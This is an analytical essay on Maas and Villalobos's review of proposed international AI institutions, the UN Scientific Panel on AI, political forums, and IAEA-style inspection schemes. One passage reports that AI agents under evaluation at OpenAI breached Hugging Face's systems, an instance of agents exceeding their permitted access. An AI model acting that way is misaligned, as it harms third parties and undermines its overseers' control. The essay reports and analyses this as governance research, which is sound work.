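# Maas and Villalobos's 2023 review of models for international AI institutions

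## What the review asked and what it found

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders often use an existing organisation as a model. Three that recur are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects for diversion to weapons; and CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. In September 2023 the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos published *International AI Institutions*, a LawAI literature review of such proposals. It sets out what kinds of international body people had proposed for AI, which existing organisations they used as models, and what critics had said about each kind.

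The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that was called the Legal Priorities Project when the review came out. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, its founders met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and worked on subjects ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before they narrowed the group's work to AI. Maas has a doctorate in law and has worked in diplomacy and in security think tanks, according to his LawAI staff profile, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*. Villalobos had just co-written one of the proposals the review describes, a global regime of AI standards, licensing and liability, with Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023).

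*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) traces the wave of calls for new bodies to the powerful commercial systems of late 2022 and early 2023, such as ChatGPT, whose risks cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that three co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, also argued for a body modelled on an existing one. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) observed that many of these discussions drew on analogies with older organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that authors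 justify the nuclear comparison by the strategic importance of both technologies, their mix of civilian and military uses, and the scale of harm they could do.

The idea of an international AI institution predates the AI boom. Maas and Villalobos include a 2013 plan by Wilson for an "Emerging Technologies Treaty" that would have covered AI. The change in 2023 was that a number of governments, international organisations and leading AI companies were willing to back a new institution publicly.

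### Where new institutions fit

Maas and Villalobos begin by distinguishing five approaches to governing AI internationally. The first relies on domestic rules that have effects abroad, such as American export controls on AI chips, or European regulation that companies end up following in other markets (the "Brussels effect"). The second, which many international lawyers prefer, is to apply existing international law. They argue that human rights law, the law of war and the rules on state responsibility are neutral about technology and already cover AI. States dealt with submarine warfare and cyberattacks in roughly this way, with mixed success. Supporters of the third approach accept that the law has gaps but would fill them by adapting existing institutions, for example by adding an AI committee to the G20 or widening the mandate of a standards body. The fourth approach is to create new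 institutions based on existing models. Supporters of the fifth think those models mostly do not fit and would invent new kinds of institution, such as "regulatory markets", in which governments license private firms to do the regulating.

The review mainly covers new institutions modeled on existing ones and, to a lesser extent, those with no existing model. Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions because they think such bodies might handle the novelty, stakes and technical features of advanced AI better than existing ones, and because the political climate of 2023 seemed unusually favorable to creating them.

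Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that creating new international AI institutions may be difficult. They warn that states now often prefer to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions, and that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. American policy has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements, and international organisations may matter less to relations between states than they once did. To their credit, Maas and Villalobos raise these problems at the start of their catalogue of new institutions. Roberts and colleagues went further the next year and recommended strengthening existing bodies instead.

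The review uses "institution" broadly to include formal intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization, small treaty secretariats such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and informal groups of states such as the G7. A proposed institution for AI could therefore be anything from an inspectorate with legal powers to a regular meeting of ministers. The review excludes treaties that create no body.

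### Seven models and how they work as a filing system

Maas and Villalobos use "model" to mean a group of institutions that share a function. They distinguish seven models and name several precedents for each. The table gives one precedent per model.

| Model | What its institutions do | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give governments a shared account of the evidence without prescribing policy | IPCC |
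| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states closer to agreement on a response, often through informal norms | G7 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and sometimes help states carry them out | ICAO |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent the spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology through inspections, licences or bans | The IAEA's safeguards, its inspections and accounting rules for nuclear material |
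| Stabilisation and emergency response | Look for weaknesses in a system, warn of emergencies and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board, a forum of central banks, finance ministries and regulators |
| International joint research | Pool money and researchers behind a common scientific goal | CERN |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology to states or people who would otherwise go without | Gavi, the vaccine partnership |

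For each model, the review describes its functions and variants, commonly cited examples, examples that look promising but that the literature has neglected, proposals for AI, and criticisms. The neglected examples are Maas and Villalobos's own contribution. Under enforcement, for instance, they suggest looking at the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species, which keeps a database of national import and export reports.

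The review covers 35 common examples, 24 underexplored ones and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The forum announcement gave slightly lower figures, with more than 33 common examples, 22 additional ones and 47 proposals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the lower number, crediting Maas and Villalobos with mapping 47 proposals.

I would not lean on either total.

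The review's main text gives no search terms or inclusion criteria, whereas Hatz's narrower survey of 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI lists the databases searched, the keywords used and the criteria for inclusion. The proposals in the review also differ widely. They include an agency for the European Union alone and a UN-backed control agency that Turchin and others call "functionally equivalent to a world government".

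The literature also covers the models unevenly, with proposals for enforcement bodies especially common and those for emergency response scarce. Maas and Villalobos found few sustained criticisms of political forums, emergency response or joint research, and they had to suggest the likely objections to emergency response themselves. The review may list few criticisms of a model only because few people had examined it.

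Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, provide a good test of the sorting. They start from eight functions that the world might need someone to perform. Four concern research and its spread: safety research, consensus on opportunities and risks, development of the most advanced systems, and access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They then group these functions into four bodies:

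- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts assess what advanced AI could do for good or ill;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which sets standards, helps states apply them and possibly monitors compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that acquires or develops advanced systems and widens access to them;
- an AI Safety Project, which gives leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models for technical safety work.

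Maas and Villalobos place the Commission under scientific consensus, the Safety Project under joint research and the Collaborative under distribution of benefits. They place the Governance Organization's standard-setting under coordination and its monitoring under enforcement. The four bodies fall under five models because the taxonomy classifies functions, and one organisation can have several.

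Assigning institutions to models involves judgement. The Collaborative might build frontier systems itself, and Ho and colleagues expect that it would probably do safety research as well, so it could fit under joint research as well as it does under distribution. Precedents can also fall under several models. The IAEA appears under coordination as a regulator, under enforcement for its safeguards, under distribution for its nuclear fuel bank, and under emergency response for a 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" could have any of these in mind. The seven models also do not imply a need for seven organisations.

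### What the authors concluded, and what they left open

Maas and Villalobos's main conclusion is that the literature offers many options, but most proposals are vague about the specific attributes an institution would need to secure AI's benefits and curb its risks. The design questions in their introduction suggest which attributes they mean. Maas and Villalobos ask whether one body should combine several functions, as the IAEA does, and whether it should hold power centrally or steer a group of other organisations. They also ask whether it needs a formal founding agreement or could start as an informal club, whether it should decide by consensus or by majority, and how it should revise its mandate as the technology changes.

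A few proposals set out their institution's structure in some detail. Gutierrez describes a forum of member states that decides by supermajority, technical bodies beneath it, and an arbitration board where developers can contest a warning about their systems. Webb's "Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation" is more typical, and in the review's summary it amounts to little more than experts from different fields setting best practices. Even Ho and colleagues, who discuss the difficulties of each of their four proposed bodies at some length, leave open whether those bodies should be new or grow out of existing organisations.

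Maas and Villalobos propose five directions for research. The first is effectiveness. The review does not measure how well any of its models or precedents worked. Maas and Villalobos say that they have not always assessed weaknesses or effectiveness, and they call such work critical for finding the models that would reduce risk in practice and not just in law. That the catalogue includes the IPCC and CERN is evidence that people cite them, but not that they succeeded or that a copy for AI would.

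The second direction is treaties without institutions, which, when they work, rely on shared expectations and reciprocity. The third covers the many organisational forms that people rarely propose for AI, including international courts, military alliances, disaster relief agencies and producers' cartels such as OPEC. The fifth concerns where states might negotiate or house a new organisation. They could use the United Nations, a regional body, a club such as the G7, a coalition that includes companies and civil society, or an informal arrangement that becomes more formal over time, as the postwar trade agreement GATT did when it became the World Trade Organization.

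The fourth direction, on combining functions, includes four hybrid designs. A comprehensive scientific consortium would combine scientific assessment, joint research and the sharing of scientific benefits. This is close to a pairing of the Commission and the Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues, who had already called that pairing obvious. A full-spectrum forum would combine scientific and political consensus-building, perhaps with emergency response. An integrated regulator would coordinate rules and verify compliance, much like the proposed Governance Organization. The most drastic hybrid, a centralised control institution, would combine non-proliferation and export controls with control over who gets access, and possibly with monitoring. Maas and Villalobos describe each design in a sentence and do not rank them.

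### Later use

Later authors have mostly used the review as a guide to existing proposals or as evidence that an idea is popular. Roberts and colleagues cite it for the growing calls for ambitious new institutions, which they then argue against. Hatz cites it for the prevalence of nuclear-inspired proposals and for how often authors invoke the IAEA. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses it to support his own proposal for an IAEA-like multilateral body that would verify the use of AI chips, citing the seven models and the IAEA's frequent appearance under enforcement as background. This shows that others have proposed similar bodies, but he has to turn to other work, on how agreements about dual-use technologies have fared, for the limits of such agencies.

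The review's most practical use is at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. It announced a hub on global AI governance in June 2026, in *What does global governance of AI look like?*. The institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists the review among the comparative studies behind its seven "building blocks" for an international regime: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. Several of these clearly derive from the review's models. The adoption is not independent, since Villalobos now works at the institute and is the site's contact. An early version of the site, from before the UN's scientific panel on AI existed, listed no existing initiatives under emergency response or compliance mechanisms.

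Maas's later work has moved away from the search for one design. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, commends him for resisting a single institutional blueprint and for taking a fragmented, evolving set of institutions seriously. It objects that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that Maas's frequent "we" hides the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. The same objection applies to a taxonomy of functions, because it describes what a body would do but not which governments and companies would have to allow it.

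## Scientific panels and political forums

The first two models in the review, scientific panels and political forums, help governments agree and leave the power to act with them.

### The case for an IPCC for AI

Advocates of an "IPCC for AI" think states cannot negotiate sensibly about a technology while they disagree about what it does, so they want experts to supply the facts and leave policy to governments. The LawAI review describes several versions of this idea. Kemp and others wanted a panel to measure, track and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a global body to advise on questions as basic as what AI is, independent enough that rival governments could base negotiations on its reports. Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory with more practical duties, such as keeping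 a standard database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems.

The IPCC's early record explains much of its appeal as a model. Governments created it in 1988, it finished its first assessment in 1990, and states agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992. Shared science may have helped states reach that treaty, but it did not make them do much under it, and global emissions kept rising for decades.

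Critics doubt that AI is ready for such a body. Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and others note that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Bak-Coleman's group proposed a panel anyway, hoping it could persuade companies to share data. Ho and colleagues, who proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, expected difficulty studying risks that have not yet appeared. Maas and Villalobos add that a panel meant to bring AI researchers together might instead start arguments among them.

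The point about timing seems the weakest of these. It is a reason to expect thin early reports, but governments that wait twenty years for the science to mature will have made their main decisions about AI without it. Access to data is a harder problem, because experts who can only summarise published research will miss what companies don't publish.

In 2018, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which became the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership launched in 2020 as a group of governments and experts working on practical projects, and it joined forces with the OECD in 2024. It did not become the standard source on what AI can do, and by 2023 several authors were again asking for a body like the IPCC. This is only weak evidence against the IPCC model, because the partnership never took on the regular global assessment that the comparison implied.

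### How the UN Scientific Panel differs from the IPCC

The UN then took up the idea. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. States committed to creating one in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel a direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and synthesise existing research on non-military AI in an annual report that should inform policy without prescribing it.

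The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal of the UN's relevance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

That consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly voted on appointing the members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and objected to a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members recorded no vote. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing ties to a state-owned bank.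 The Panel includes two Americans despite the US vote against the appointments.

Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the Panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The table draws on his comparison, the founding resolution, and a critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*.

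| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Role of governments | Help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members but do not approve the reports |
| Rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states decides them | The Panel has to write its own |
| Members' outside interests | Members disclose them confidentially to a standing committee | Members must disclose them; four of the 40 work mainly for big US technology firms |

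Much of this comes from a disagreement among governments. Developing countries wanted states to have some say over the Panel's administration and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Panel had to define its methods from scratch while producing its first report.

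Keeping governments out makes the UN Scientific Panel fast. IPCC approval sessions have become harder as climate politics has grown more difficult, and an AI assessment that took six years would describe obsolete systems. But a government that has accepted a summary line by line will find it awkward to dispute the science later, a benefit that critics of the IPCC can overlook. No government has accepted anything in the Panel's reports, and the United States can ignore them with little consequence.

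The Panel is also less insulated from states than the table suggests. The UN General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029, and the Panel depends partly on donations. Its secretariat raises a similar problem. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to do that job, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, yet the head of that office coordinates it. However, the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, and the Panel's findings do not need UN approval.

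### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. According to the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that those who use them rarely measure their real-world effects.

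Some of the Panel's most useful material concerns people that frontier AI research tends to neglect. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The Panel also listed questions it could not yet answer with confidence, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy.

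The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The Panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. An IPCC-style process could not have responded that quickly, but the Panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

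Tucker and colleagues raise the most serious objections to the July report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended the Panel, so the objections don't come from hostility to the idea. They argue that the Panel should document scientific disagreement but instead smoothed it into a "broad consensus". This seems right, because the Panel states that members need not endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points divided them or how the Panel settled those disagreements. In February, Britain had asked the Panel to agree on procedures for settling disagreements and to publish them.

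Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems and then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. The objection is fair in general, but one of their examples is weak, because the estimate of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer comes from METR, an outside evaluator. I give even less weight to their complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms, because much of the Panel's report deals with child safety, human rights and language.

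Conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions, and the July report contains no declarations of members' interests. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such links do not show that anyone altered a finding, but published declarations would let outsiders judge for themselves.

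Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the UN Panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to work with some autonomy. The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who sets their goals. Salvaggio worries that policymakers will copy this wording and overlook the developers. But the Panel offered the definition as a broad introduction, and Salvaggio concedes that the same report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

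The Panel closely resembles an existing project, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. For the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) drew on over 100 experts. Advisers came from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and the authors had full discretion over the content. The organisers decided early on that authors could record dissenting views, under procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024).

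The two projects overlap heavily. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Balaraman Ravindran took part in both. The Panel cites the Safety Report for one of its own central points, that policymakers must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation. The Safety Report looks scientifically stronger, with more contributors and clearer procedures. The Panel covers more subjects, including AI's benefits, and has a General Assembly mandate, which a summit of invited countries could not give.

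### Few members or many

Governments that accept the same facts can still want different things, and political forums exist to narrow those differences. Designing one involves a trade-off between broad membership and deep agreement. Clubs such as the G7 can move quickly because their members already agree on much, while a forum open to everyone takes longer and may settle on only what its least willing member will accept.

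Proposals in the LawAI review differ on how wide membership should be. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed a coalition to promote democratic norms and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation, based in a neutral country, that would start out fairly informal and give national policymakers non-binding guidance. Supporters of wide membership warn that leaving out China could split the regime, or that disputes over who is invited could wreck negotiations.

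The number of members a forum needs depends on its subject. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so a forum on the most advanced systems could be small, but it would need both countries. A forum on access to AI, or on languages that current systems handle badly, would make little sense without the states that lack access or where those languages are spoken.

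Maas and Villalobos suggest that one way around the trade-off is for a few committed states to begin and others to join later. Their example is the 1998 Lysøen Declaration by Canada and Norway, which grew into a network of 11 states. They credit the network with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, among other achievements. But states had already signed that treaty in December 1997, so the network could at most have helped bring it into force and persuade more states to join. The landmine campaign still supports their broader point, since willing states went ahead without the major military powers. The drawback is that the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

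### A new institution or the existing ones

Roberts and colleagues favour strengthening existing bodies. They argue that competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities would obstruct a new one. A new body would need money, staff and a mandate before it did anything useful. The UN's timetable partly supports their view. Twenty-one months passed between the commitment to a scientific panel and the panel's preliminary report, even though a panel is about the least demanding institution states could create.

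The case for a new institution rests on what existing ones leave undone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed existing summits, standards bodies and partnerships and judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN agencies also compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments at one another's expense. Giving each agency a little more AI work could make this competition worse.

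Maas does not clearly belong to either side. In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, he refuses to back a single blueprint. This suits a field in which nobody knows what the technology will require in five years, but it is less helpful to a government that has to decide this year whether to join an international body.

The UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance mixes the two approaches. It is a new forum, but the General Assembly fitted it into existing conferences, for at most two days a year, and told the Secretariat to support it within existing resources. Governments, companies and civil society discuss AI there but do not negotiate agreements, and two co-chairs write a summary. Delegates received the Panel's report five days before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

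The second Dialogue offers one chance for something firmer. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it.

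China has backed a more formal organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 to help developing countries gain from AI and to coordinate rules and technical standards. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement for the organisation, which is based in Shanghai. A treaty organisation can outlast a change of government more easily than a two-day meeting can, but states normally have to ratify such an agreement before it takes effect. The signatories are also only about 15% of the UN's members, and the United States is unlikely to join, having voted against even a panel of scientists. WAICO could help its members share technology and training, but it cannot settle how the two leading AI powers treat each other's systems.

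### How to tell whether they matter

High attendance at the Dialogue or frequent citations of the Panel would show only that people had noticed them. Statements by UN officials would also be weak evidence of their influence, because officials cannot commit governments.

Better evidence would be a government that changed a law or budget against its earlier position and cited one of the Panel's findings as the reason. The September brief, in which the Panel reviewed practices that aviation and medicine already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, allows a fairly clean test. Researchers could check whether states that engaged with the Panel adopt such rules for AI agents sooner than similar states that did not. They would have to account for states that were already planning the rules, and for the incident itself, which might have prompted governments to act even without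 a panel to explain it.

The text that comes out of the 2027 consultations will matter more for the Dialogue than the number of countries that welcome it. The Dialogue will have achieved something if governments accept a commitment that one of them opposed in 2026 and then report what they did about it. WAICO should be judged by whether its members follow its standards when doing so costs their own companies money. China's conduct will be the most informative because China has the most to lose.

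## Common rules and inspection

Governments can accept a panel's findings and praise them in a forum without acting on them. Institutions that coordinate or enforce rules aim to prevent this, either by getting states to adopt similar rules at home or by checking that states and companies follow existing rules.

### Certifying countries through trade

In 2023, Villalobos, Trager and colleagues proposed one of the most developed coordination schemes, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual AI systems. Each government would set up a regulator to supervise the developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether that regulator met international minimum standards of oversight.

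Participating states would enforce the standards through trade barriers. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised AI chips. A state could be required to apply both measures to be certified, so that members could not profit by trading with outsiders. If a country let its developers train dangerous systems unsupervised, its AI companies would lose foreign customers. A local carmaker that used their software would lose foreign customers too, which would give it a reason to lobby for a proper regulator.

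The aviation precedent is ICAO, which sets safety standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries whose regulators fail cannot open new routes to the United States. Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

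According to the LawAI review, one advantage of the scheme is that domestic regulators would inspect developers, which would protect trade secrets better than international inspection. That protection matters a great deal if the United States and China are both to join. The organisation could offer to monitor developers for governments that could not yet do so themselves.

Aviation is an easier case, though, because a foreign airliner has to land at an airport. A customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a gearbox, so members would have to rely on companies' own declarations about their supply chains. The threat of exclusion would also be weaker if the United States and China both stayed out, because members would be cutting themselves off from most of the leading AI systems.

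Even willing states would have to agree on the standards. Von Ingersleben, whose work the review summarises, found that American and Chinese technical experts readily collaborate in standards bodies, but that governments are much less willing to work together on ethical standards. This is a reason to agree on how to test models before trying to agree on the values they should reflect.

Chowdhury proposed a global body for generative AI that would bypass national regulators. It could order companies to change a model's design or stop its use, and those companies would fund it unconditionally. Her plan would work even where the national regulator is weak, but states would have to give up powers that Trager and colleagues would let them keep.

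### The case for an IAEA for AI

Proposals for enforcement usually use the IAEA as a model. In 2023, OpenAI's founders called for a similar international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a system, and set security requirements. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They argued that superintelligence, like nuclear energy, could be dangerous enough to need special treatment, while ordinary AI products could stay under national rules.

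Chesterman, a legal scholar, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with a narrow mandate and enforcement that escalates in steps. His main red line is the weaponisation of AI, in which he includes autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and any system that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. The agency would write safety standards, share information about "rogue" systems and develop the forensic skill to trace who built them. Chesterman would also copy the IAEA's internal structure, in which a Board of Governors supervises operations between annual meetings of all members.

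The Elders, a group of former world leaders, made their case on the grounds of peace and human rights. They wanted the UN General Assembly to ask the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. A treaty would give the agency a firm legal basis, but the Commission is a strange choice for an urgent problem, since it took from the 1950s until 2001 to finish its rules on state responsibility.

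Some proposals go much further, such as Nindler's suggestion that the UN Security Council could in extreme cases authorise force against a state that broke the rules. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so the threat would apply only to countries that matter less in AI.

### How the IAEA got its powers

The IAEA took forty years to become the institution these proposals describe. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only after states adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, dates from 1997. Sepasspour and Law both cite this history as a warning, because there may not be forty years to build a similar institution for AI.

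The last of these steps followed a serious failure in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The inspectors concentrated on the sites and material that Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at a complex they had been visiting regularly. An AI inspectorate that looked only at declared training runs would have the same weakness.

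Supporters of an agency can argue, however, that the IAEA was able to expand in 1968 and 1997 because it already existed, with trained staff and member states used to receiving them. A weak agency founded now might be worth having for the same reason, provided governments do not mistake it for a strong one.

A bigger difficulty is which countries the IAEA inspects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards in states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspection only of civilian facilities that they volunteer. An IAEA for AI would instead have to focus its inspections on those two countries, which lead the field. The IAEA's record offers little evidence that such powers would allow this.

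Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux, who thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. Boudreaux doubts a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. If he is right, a better-drafted inspection plan will not help much by itself.

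### Can anyone inspect software?

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors can compare a plant's records with the material on site and check whether any is missing. An AI model is a file, and someone can copy it without removing the original. Stewart therefore argues that safeguards in the IAEA's sense will not work for AI. Kaushik and Korda object that the idea is too broad, and compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission.

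The best reply is to count the hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make those chips. Shavit's plan shows how inspection might work:

- Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can quietly build up a hoard.
- The chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training.
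- Developers keep a record of each large training run.
- Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the declared run.

Other proposals in the review cover parts of the same system. Balwit discusses a registry of advanced chips. Guest combines monitoring built into chips with visits to data centres, and the campaign group PauseAI wants training runs above a certain size to require an agency's approval.

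Hardware monitoring addresses the objection about counting, but only for large projects. It does little about models that have already been trained and copied. Developers also keep getting the same performance from less computing power, so a fixed threshold catches less each year. Monitoring would also need chips with the right features, and millions of chips without them are already in use.

Drexel and Depp think that states would refuse such intrusive oversight even if the technology worked. Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz summarises, partly supports this view. Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspecting a frontier laboratory would expose at least as much sensitive information.

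Stewart's less demanding alternative is modelled on the IAEA's advisory missions, in which international experts visit a country at its invitation and assess how it protects nuclear material and facilities. An AI version could review a national regulator or a company's security and recommend improvements. States might well accept this, and it would help governments that are building a regulator from scratch. But a government with something to hide would not invite a mission, so advisory missions cannot replace inspection where the worry is deliberate evasion.

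Howard objects that central control over who may build frontier AI would favour the laboratories that already lead and malicious actors willing to steal their models. Controls on chips raise the same problem between countries. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime. Howard's worry is reasonable, because the founders of a leading AI company have asked for an inspectorate. A capability threshold would spare small firms today, but by the time they reached it, today's leaders would already have approval.

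Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite the many differences, because most of its uses do not need the two technologies to be alike. It supplies a vocabulary for rivalry between states, gets people to take ambitious proposals seriously, and can show which nuclear methods would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it does little to justify copying it.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

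Most of this argument relies on examples, which can be chosen selectively. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) examined the evidence more broadly. It collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and ran a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, on the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on security, human rights and the environment mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms appeared able to improve the results.

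This gives some support to Trager and colleagues, whose scheme includes enforcement and works through trade. The support is indirect because trade treaties may succeed when members already want the trade, which is different from using trade to force a safety rule on a reluctant state. The pooled studies also compare states that chose to join a treaty with states that did not, and those groups differ in many other ways.

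An average can also hide important exceptions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA probably help explain the lower number, but so do American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

### A convention first and details later

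Villalobos and Maas returned to treaties in a later chapter, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, which considers a framework convention on AI. In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and a procedure for meeting, then add detailed protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained almost no specific obligations, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. The 1992 climate convention used the same method with much poorer results.

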